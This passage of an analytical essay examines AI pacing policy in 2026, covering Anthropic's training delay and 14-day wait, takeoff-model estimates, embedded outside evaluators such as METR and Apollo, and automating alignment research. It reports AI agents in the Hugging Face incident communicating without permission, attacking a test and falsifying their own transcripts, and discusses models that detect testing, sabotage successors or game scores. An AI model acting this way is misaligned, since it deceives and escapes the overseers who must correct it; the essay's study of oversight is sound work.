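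Amodei rejects this because he believes a pause would let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first, and that people can build it safely. The disagreement depends mostly on how long the remaining safety work would take compared with how long the American lead will last. In the invented example from the first section, the shortfall is two years. If American companies were one year ahead of China, they could spend that year on safety and still be a year short. If the true shortfall is under a year, a slowdown in the United States could be enough. Lifland expects the work to take far longer than the American lead will last, so he considers an agreement with China essential.

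The pause would use up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate, and by October the American president had rejected cooperation on AI safety. An agreement would also require intrusive inspections that might expose commercial and military secrets, and it would delay the benefits of better AI for as long as it lasted. Under Amodei's plan, if the work took longer than the lead allowed, American companies would have to speed up again just when the models had become most dangerous. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he doesn't explain how that would help if its rivals carried on.

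### Adapting instead

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast capabilities improve. They expect capability progress to stay fast and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. They want to reform institutions and make society more resilient, and they consider resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

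A country can start building resilience without anyone else's consent, which is an advantage over pacing. A hospital that patches its software and keeps tested backups is safer from an AI-assisted attack, whether the model came from California, China or a free download. Such preparations reduce the shortfall in safety work by getting some of it done outside the AI companies.

The argument is weaker when a system escapes before it becomes a product, because slow adoption then protects people less. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents caused harm from inside a developer's own tests, without hospitals or banks having to adopt them. Stronger defences would still limit the damage, but probably not if the system could outwit the people maintaining them.

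Resilience and pacing are compatible, and some policy proposals include both. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster development of technologies that help society withstand disruption and of tools for verifying agreements between countries that distrust each other. It also favours extending the American lead and keeping international cooperation possible. These measures would be useful whether or not governments later slow AI.

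### Opposition and suspicion

Huang's objection is more basic, since he doesn't accept that safety requires slower progress. At the signing of the accord, he said that trust and innovation "are not in conflict". In Paris in June 2025, he had argued that developing AI safely means developing it in the open, and criticised what he took to be Amodei's view that only a few companies should build it. Anthropic denied that Amodei had said this. Open development does let more people find faults, and slower progress has drawbacks, such as delayed cures. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

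Huang also runs the company that sells most of the chips for training AI, so a slowdown would probably hurt its sales. Many other people have money at stake. Axios estimated that about 40 percent of the value of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI. These financial interests don't refute Huang's argument, but they make opposition to a slowdown likely whatever the merits of slowing down. His argument is stronger for faults that outsiders can find and developers can fix than for dangerous abilities, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

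Amodei faces the opposite suspicion, that frightening forecasts and strict rules serve Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* asserts in its headline that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". Rules can have that effect. If testing and audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1 percent of it on them, while one with $100 million spends 20 percent. A limit on the pace of development can also make it harder for anyone to overtake the leader. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time to do safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage, which is close to what his critics suspect.

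Lawmakers can reduce this problem by, for example, applying the rules only to companies that spend very large sums on training. The proposals for embedded evaluators and waiting periods are aimed at frontier companies, so they would burden Anthropic and its closest rivals more than a start-up. Anthropic also lost three weeks of sales of its best models when the government used the kind of power Anthropic had asked for. The suspicion is strongest when a company supports only limits that also bind its competitors, which is one reason to look closely at Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run without waiting for anyone else.

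## Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Dario Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Anthropic wanted the next generation of models to have better alignment, and better protection for their weights, than it could provide at the time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

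Some news reports confused this delay, which concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, with a separate pause in releasing models close to launch. Anthropic had recently stopped the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

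Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from its capability teams to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were about to follow. To make its models harder to steal, the company put the most sensitive ones on restricted computing clusters. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, many of them found by its models.

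After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security staff may use the model immediately. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

As Lifland points out, the training delay does not stop research and development. Capability researchers can still run smaller experiments, improve their training methods and get help from existing models. Customers can still use the models that Anthropic has already released.

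### The proposed law

Amodei presented these steps as a first attempt to follow rules that he wants Congress to impose on companies at or near the frontier. He proposed five principles:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block releases, internal use and training runs.
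- Every company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- Companies would wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
- The government would pace the frontier as a whole, for example by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

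Several of these rules would cover models that a company uses only internally, which the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would not.

For the last principle, Amodei was open to limiting companies' compute for AI research but preferred blocking models, which would give companies a reason to develop safer technology. He suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when to step in. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness even when they comply with the new rules. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agreed about state law and liability but rejected much of the reasoning around them.

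### How a wait slows recursive self-improvement

For years, companies have used AI models for routine research tasks, such as writing code to filter training data. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor, which would build the next, without any human intervening or understanding the work. Amodei calls this full recursive self-improvement. He thinks no model can do it yet, one may be able to soon, and any company would be reckless to allow it. The waiting period is his attempt to set a limit somewhere between the two extremes.

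A better model speeds up research, and faster research produces the next model sooner. If researchers have to wait before using each new model, each cycle takes longer. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

But researchers keep working during the wait with the previous model, which may be almost as good. Suppose, for illustration, that the new model makes research 3 times as fast as it would be without AI, and the old model makes it 2.5 times as fast. In 60 days, researchers would complete 180 days' worth of unaided work with the new model, or 150 with the old one. With the new model, they could make up the missing 30 days of unaided work in 10 days, so a 60-day wait would delay the research by only 10 days.

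More generally, if the wait lasts L days, the old model speeds up research by a factor of b and the new one by a factor of a, then

delay = L × (1 − b/a).

The delay cannot be longer than the wait, and it is nearly as long only if the new model is far more useful than the old one. The table continues the example for four generations, each improving on the last by a larger margin.

| Generation | Speed-up from old model | Speed-up from new model | Delay from a 60-day wait (days) | Delay from a 14-day wait (days) |
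|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 24 | 5.6 |
| Total | | | 69 | 16.1 |

Repeated 60-day waits add up, so they can postpone the final result by more than 60 days. A wait of fixed length has little effect while AI speeds up research slowly, but restrains it more as the loop accelerates. This is because a model then falls further behind in 60 days, and researchers who are stuck with it lose more.

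The table assumes that building each successor takes longer than the wait. If a company finished a new model every 30 days, a 60-day wait would keep its capability researchers two generations behind the newest model.

The wait also helps safety research directly, because safety staff get the better model first. In the first generation of the example, they could work at 3 times the unaided speed for 60 days while capability researchers worked at 2.5 times. This advantage would be smaller if AI were less useful for safety research than for capability research.

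### Estimates of the time gained

Two groups have estimated the effect of these measures with a takeoff model, which simulates how AI research accelerates as AI systems do more of it. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to estimate how much later superintelligence would arrive. Lifland reports the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones: an AI system that matches the best human AI researchers and so fully automates AI research, and one that can automate nearly all white-collar work.

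| Measure | Outcome | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | AI Futures Project |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
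| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | AI Futures Project |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 3.5 to 5 months | AI Futures Project |

The AI Futures Project's figures are medians of wide distributions. For the longer wait, the project assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and applied to every incremental model improvement, which it called generous. For the shorter wait, it assumed that Anthropic would follow the rule throughout the takeoff, although the company has so far promised only an experiment.

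The training delay has a much smaller estimated effect because it happens once and holds up only one activity. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods for the January run, so the delayed model may be better than the November one would have been. The forum post *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) makes a similar point when it rejects a wait between training runs, partly because improved algorithms would pile up in the meantime. Even if the true effect were a week, that would be only a sixth of the announced delay.

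The effects of the waits differ mainly because they are measured on different outcomes. In these simulations, fully automated AI research arrives before superintelligence, so fewer new models have gone through a wait when it arrives. A longer wait also has less effect per day. By Gould and Bostock's figures, the 14-day rule delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and the 60-day rule by about 2.1. This is probably because the longer wait slows progress more, so the older model falls behind less quickly.

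Gould and Bostock's results fit well with the AI Futures Project's, but this is weak confirmation because both depend on the AI Futures Project's view of how a takeoff would go. Another view can give very different dates. In *AI Takeoff*, forum user ronbodkin (2026) adapted the model to treat some research judgement as hard for AI to learn, in particular the judgement of whether a good test score will turn into real usefulness. The original model assumed that AI learns this as quickly as other research skills. Changing that one assumption moved the predicted arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029, a shift of 20 months, which is about five times the effect of a 60-day wait.

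Competition can also reduce the gain. If Anthropic alone waited 14 days each time, and a rival that did not wait was 20 days behind, the world would gain at most 20 days, even if Anthropic's progress slowed by 37 days.

In the invented example from the first section, researchers complete 300 researcher-years of safety work a year and are still 600 short when the dangerous capability arrives. A 126-day delay would give them time to complete about 104 of those. The 14-day wait would give them time for about 30, and the training delay for two or three. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposals would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

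The transfer of staff received less attention than the delay but could matter more. In the same example, 100 additional safety researchers would do 200 researcher-years of work in two years, almost twice what the 60-day wait would add. The real effect would be smaller at first, because someone who has spent years making training runs more efficient needs time to become a good alignment researcher, and some of those moved will work on security or monitoring. The transfer also takes experienced people away from capability research, an effect that no simulation of the wait includes.

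### When the clock starts

Anthropic's 14-day wait begins after it has trained a model. But a model can be useful well before training ends, and developers routinely save intermediate versions, called checkpoints. If staff could use a late checkpoint to design experiments, they would get much of the benefit before the wait began. A company also has to decide which models advance the frontier, and Anthropic has already struggled to judge whether it crossed its own threshold for automated research.

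annawang's design, published almost three weeks before Amodei's essay, deals with some of these problems. A developer would send an outside auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint that identifies one exact set of weights. It could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. Continuing to train the checkpoint would not count as using it. The rule would cover a whole family of models once any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait, and a developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could release a specific checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that was already causing damage.

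The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel proposed a different condition in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use it for at least 90 days. Patel worries that companies will otherwise stop releasing their best models, because preparing a model for customers takes work that does not speed up research. He also argues that if a company's safeguards are too weak to release a model publicly, the company should not trust that model to build the next one.

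Patel's rule would have kept Anthropic's unreleased models out of capability research during its pause in releases. Under Anthropic's own rule, a new model can start on that research after 14 days, even if the company considers its misuse filters too weak for general release. Using a model internally while withholding it from the public is much easier to defend if the main danger is misuse, since Anthropic's engineers are unlikely to ask for help with a bioweapon, than if the danger is that the model itself has the wrong goals. The drawback of Patel's rule is that it would give powerful models earlier to millions of people, including some who will look for ways around the safeguards. He would allow companies time to build those safeguards first, and would let public versions refuse to help with frontier AI research.

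### Is it enough?

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thought the offer was far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing control, and that research would stop completely during each 14-day wait. The waits would then gain 6 × 14 = 84 days in total. Häggström considered both assumptions generous. If the old model were five-sixths as useful as the new one, as in the first generation of the invented example, the six waits would gain only 14 days.

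Häggström's deeper objection was that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait but will not adopt one alone. Häggström believes that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its competitors do, and should preferably abandon the project.

A commenter replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defended Amodei's reluctance to stop alone with a hypothetical argument. If things have an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic builds advanced AI quickly, and a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone. The conclusion follows from the numbers, but every company in a race can believe that it is the careful one. The argument also leaves out the possibility that a dramatic halt by a leading company would push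 governments to restrain the others, as some supporters of stopping alone hope.

Mowshowitz criticized the strategy behind the measures, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". Under this strategy, Anthropic builds frontier models so that its safety practices will influence the rest of the industry. Amodei acknowledged that a leading company also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that even the best safety practices are still woefully inadequate. On that view, accepting more acceleration for a chance to spread those practices makes little sense.

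Other critics were already pressing the company. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day of its stock market debut, and a few days earlier a coalition organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had also broken with the company in recent months. The criticism gave Anthropic a reason to want visible safety measures, though this doesn't show that the company acted for that reason.

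*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead. If a Chinese company is 6 to 12 months behind, six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of the lead.

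This measure of what Anthropic gives up is connected to the AI Futures Project's measure of what the world gains. If research continues well enough that dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days later, Anthropic's research lead also shrinks by only a few days. The sacrifice would then be mostly commercial, because customers might get the next model six weeks late. Investors did not seem worried about that, since Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day of the announcement, though shares move for many reasons.

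The rise in the share price does support another part of Amodei's argument, that good practices can spread. If investors don't punish a company for slowing down a little, its rivals have less of an excuse for not doing the same. Amodei says practices also spread through recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it.

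OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails on the same day, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). But supporting guardrails is easier than adopting a waiting period. A similar waiting period at OpenAI or Google DeepMind in the next few months would be much better evidence that the practice spreads. The 14 days would also be more useful then, because no close rival could use them to catch up.

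### How to tell whether the time was well used

In September, Amodei wrote that the industry "must make wise use of the time we gain". Starting the delayed run in January would not show that Anthropic had done so, because it might have started then anyway. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training regardless. Records of how Anthropic used its chips could help answer this. If it normally starts a large pretraining run soon after finishing the last one, and this time gave some of the free chips to safety work, then the delay was not just a gap that would have occurred anyway.

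Anthropic could be more informative by publishing the standard of alignment and security that the January model has to meet before training begins. Outsiders could then see whether the company met the standard, and extending the delay if it did not would be good evidence that it took the standard seriously. An outside team could test security by trying to steal the weights before and after the improvements. The figure of 18,000 fixed problems is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were or how many remain. Anthropic could also report how much work it takes to get around the misuse filters now and when releases resume.

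An improvement in alignment is harder to demonstrate because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic would need tests it had not used while improving its methods, and evidence from ordinary use inside the company.

Anthropic should record what staff find during each 14-day wait and what they do about it. If they occasionally find something that restricts a model's use or extends its wait, the period is working as a safety check. If they never do, the models may be safe or the tests may be too weak. Two weeks is also a short time to notice problems that appear only when many agents work together for long periods. The outside evaluators Anthropic has given access could examine these records, if the company lets them publish their conclusions.

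## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Nobody outside Anthropic can check whether its capability researchers leave a new model alone for 14 days. Outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's promise of compute either. A company that makes a safety promise usually holds the records that would show whether it kept it, and it has commercial reasons to interpret unclear evidence in its own favour.

A company's public report can mislead readers even if nobody lies. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version included the admission that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", as Brinsa recounted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). The omission mattered because a factor of two was one way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Outsiders know about it because METR had read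 the private version.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Until recently, outside testers usually received a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is too late. A misaligned model can do harm inside the company long before release, for example by sabotaging its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Finally, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

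Apollo, which tests models for deception, hopes to do this embedded work, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face incident supports its argument. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. Testers who saw only finished products would never have examined it.

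Embedded evaluators have access similar to an employee's, so they can see much more than a tester who has only the finished model. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that they can watch models take shape in training, follow decisions about those models and speak directly to staff. A tester with the finished model might discover that it cheats on programming tasks, while an embedded evaluator could also find out whether it cheated during training, who noticed and what they did about it.

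### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and a workspace in Anthropic's offices. They can use internal tools and systems on nearly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

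*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR will publish its risk assessments and that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic can still require METR to remove some sensitive information. The evaluators cannot stop a training run or a release, so their influence depends on what they can persuade Anthropic to do and what they can tell the public.

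METR relies on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier companies, though it uses large amounts of free model access. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, enough to make it less dependent on any one donor.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits those criteria poorly because Anthropic pays it, and Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

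### Six days at OpenAI

For METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI admitted two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research. They planned a two-day visit at the end of July 2026. OpenAI invited them back twice in August, first to answer their questions about how it had assembled the data and then to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

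The team eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored than in stealing the answers. OpenAI published its own account, which METR did not see in advance.

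OpenAI also set the scope of METR's work, which excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of the company's investigation and its planned fixes. METR could therefore describe what the agents did, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming or whether the fixes would work. METR had published a more demanding standard the day before the first visit. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run all the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

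The evidence was not fully reliable, because some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. METR found such changes, all small, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read. Greenblatt, who did most of the analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because the team relied so heavily on AI agents. These agents were about as capable as the ones under investigation, and if they had shared the attackers' aims, they could have hidden evidence from the team.

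### How METR came to see Anthropic's internal data

METR's access to Anthropic grew over about a year. In October 2025 it published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, for which Anthropic had shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the report. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its argument about the danger from automated research and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

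METR carried out two assessments for Anthropic's August risk report, under different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal report. The assessment of how much AI was speeding up research drew on much more evidence, including other private data and interviews with staff.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also published its doubts about the threshold for automated AI research, which it found plausible that Anthropic had met. Five days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. The review may not have prompted the disclosure, but Anthropic would have found it harder to deny meeting the threshold after an informed outsider had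 publicly called that plausible.

Anthropic said its redactions to the assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR responded with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table shows readers where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of that evidence.

### The other companies

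Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two groups that study the inner workings of models, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

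METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to intermediate versions of the model and to monitoring records. Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thought made it look more like a contractor. These investigations are useful, but an evaluator with access to only one training run cannot investigate a concern that leads to another part of the company.

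The terms of publication also differ:

| Work | What the company can keep out of the published report |
|---|---|
| METR's incident investigation at OpenAI, August 2026 | Any non-public information |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October 2026 | The entire review, though Anthropic removed nothing |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November 2026 | Any non-public information, but METR can say whether its findings depended on it |
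| Apollo's assessment at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but makes it harder for Apollo to report a warning from an employee who has no supporting documents.

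Google and Meta have accepted a more limited arrangement. In a one-month pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, they, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's list of past partners also includes Amazon but not xAI. Google, Meta and xAI all signed the White House Accord, which calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but a company could meet that description with an annual visit.

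### The comparison with bank supervisors

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. American regulators station supervisors at the largest banks, where they read internal documents and question managers throughout the year. A bank cannot send these supervisors away, and the law lets them demand records, order the bank to stop an unsafe practice and impose fines. Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

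Evaluators have one advantage over bank supervisors, whose findings about individual banks are mostly confidential. METR can tell the public that a company's argument is weak, and did so in May. That gives a company a reason to correct its mistakes even though METR cannot order it to.

Bank supervisors came to share the banks' view even though they had legal powers over them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine what had gone wrong with its supervision. His 2009 report described supervisors who deferred to the banks and were reluctant to disagree with colleagues. One told him they had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Carmen Segarra, who examined Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, later alleged that her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding and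 then fired her. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds.

Evaluators at AI companies face similar pressures. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, some of whom work in the same shared research centre as METR. Gyges pointed out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

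METR also acknowledged that needing an invitation put pressure on its investigators at OpenAI. They knew their report might discourage companies from admitting outsiders after future incidents, and wrote that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but readers cannot assume that the report's tone and emphasis were unaffected by the need for OpenAI's goodwill.

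An invented example shows how much such caution could matter. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a company has a serious safety problem. If the company would declare itself safe either way, its declaration leaves the chance at 20 percent. If evaluators would find and report 70 percent of such problems, without false alarms, a clean report lowers the chance to 7 percent. If, to protect their access, they left out half of the problems they found, a clean report would lower it only to 14 percent. Such evaluators would still be better than none, but the public would need to know that they were withholding findings.

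A law requiring AI companies to admit evaluators, as Amodei proposes, would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill. It would work less well if companies could choose their evaluators. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide changed its legal form, which moved it to a regulator with a reputation for leniency. If allowed to choose, an AI company could similarly replace METR with a more agreeable evaluator and still comply with the law.

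### Few people, secret evidence and immature methods

METR's website lists about 25 technical staff besides its leadership, so a team of six at one company would equal about a quarter of them. Teams of that size at five companies would need 30 people, leaving nobody for other research. Money alone cannot quickly solve this, because the people best qualified to judge frontier training runs mostly work for the companies that do them.

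Sharing evaluators between companies would make better use of the few there are. Apollo Research argues that detecting scheming takes skills that product development does not require, and that outside specialists can apply those skills at several developers. They could also recognise problems they had already seen at another company. But evaluators who work at more companies could leak more secrets between them.

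METR tries to prevent this by dividing information into six levels of confidentiality. METR says that only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename. This protects the companies but leaves fewer colleagues who can check the work. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators also need to keep some test questions hidden from developers. A company that saw the questions could train its model to pass, and hiding them is harder for evaluators who work on the company's own equipment.

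Even evaluators with ideal access would have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, therefore thinks it is too early to rely on auditors. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against established rules, whereas AI companies seldom make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can dispute it and develop better standards.

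That conflicts with the heavy redactions in METR's own assessment of Anthropic. Some of the redacted details would help rivals build more capable models, and publishing them immediately could leave less time for safety work. Setting a fixed expiry date for redactions would be a reasonable compromise in many cases, since a training method that gives a company an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year. Information that would help someone attack a system or build a weapon would need to stay secret longer.

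## Using AI systems to do safety research

A shortage of qualified people limits safety research as well as outside evaluation. Anthropic's alignment researchers write that they have far more promising directions than people to work on them. AI agents could do some of this work, and more of it as they improve. Anthropic argues that handing alignment research to AI matters more once AI helps build its successors, because it would "let safety research keep pace". OpenAI's Superalignment team had a similar plan in 2023.

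It would not be enough for AI to speed up both kinds of research equally. In the invented example from the first section, researchers finish 600 of the 1,200 researcher-years of safety work before the dangerous capability arrives. If AI makes safety work s times as fast and capability work c times as fast, the amount they finish in time is

600 × s/c.

Equal speed-ups cancel out, so to finish all 1,200, safety work has to speed up by twice the factor that capability work does. If capability progress becomes twice as fast, which is roughly what METR estimates has happened at Anthropic on well-specified tasks, safety work has to become four times as fast. The required speed-up may keep growing because, as Lorica points out, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop capability research from accelerating further over the next year.

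### How the work is divided

A person starts by choosing a problem and a way to score solutions. The problem might be that a model gives in when a user insists on something false, and the score might be how often the model sticks to the truth on several standard tests. AI agents then read earlier research, propose a training method, write the code, train the model and submit it for scoring. They post their results where other agents can read them, and use what they learn to choose the next experiment. Finally, people check whether the winning method does what its score suggests, preferably on tests and models that the agents never saw.

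The agents can repeat this loop hundreds of times without a break, but only if a computer can calculate the score. If a person had to judge every attempt, the loop could run only as fast as that person worked.

### Training a strong model with a weak one

Anthropic's first trial, from April 2026, looked at how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers, a problem the Superalignment team had studied earlier. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, measured success by the "performance gap recovered". A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. If the teacher gets 60 percent of questions right, and training on correct answers would bring the strong model to 80 percent, a method that brings it to 70 percent scores 0.5.

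The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The agents had many more working hours than the two researchers and could submit unlimited attempts for scoring, so some of the 0.97 comes from a long search for whatever did well on one particular test. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. Wen and colleagues also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. They suspected that they had not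 found the right way to draw out the larger model's knowledge, but they also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they start with.

Agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when people gave each one a different, loosely worded direction than when the agents chose for themselves. Those left to choose soon converged on a few approaches.

### Ten alignment failures

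The August 2026 trial is stronger evidence, because it covered more problems and checked the results in more ways. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten faults that researchers already know how to measure, including sycophancy, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for a training method that would reduce it in a small open model. Each attempt could use one chip for about half an hour.

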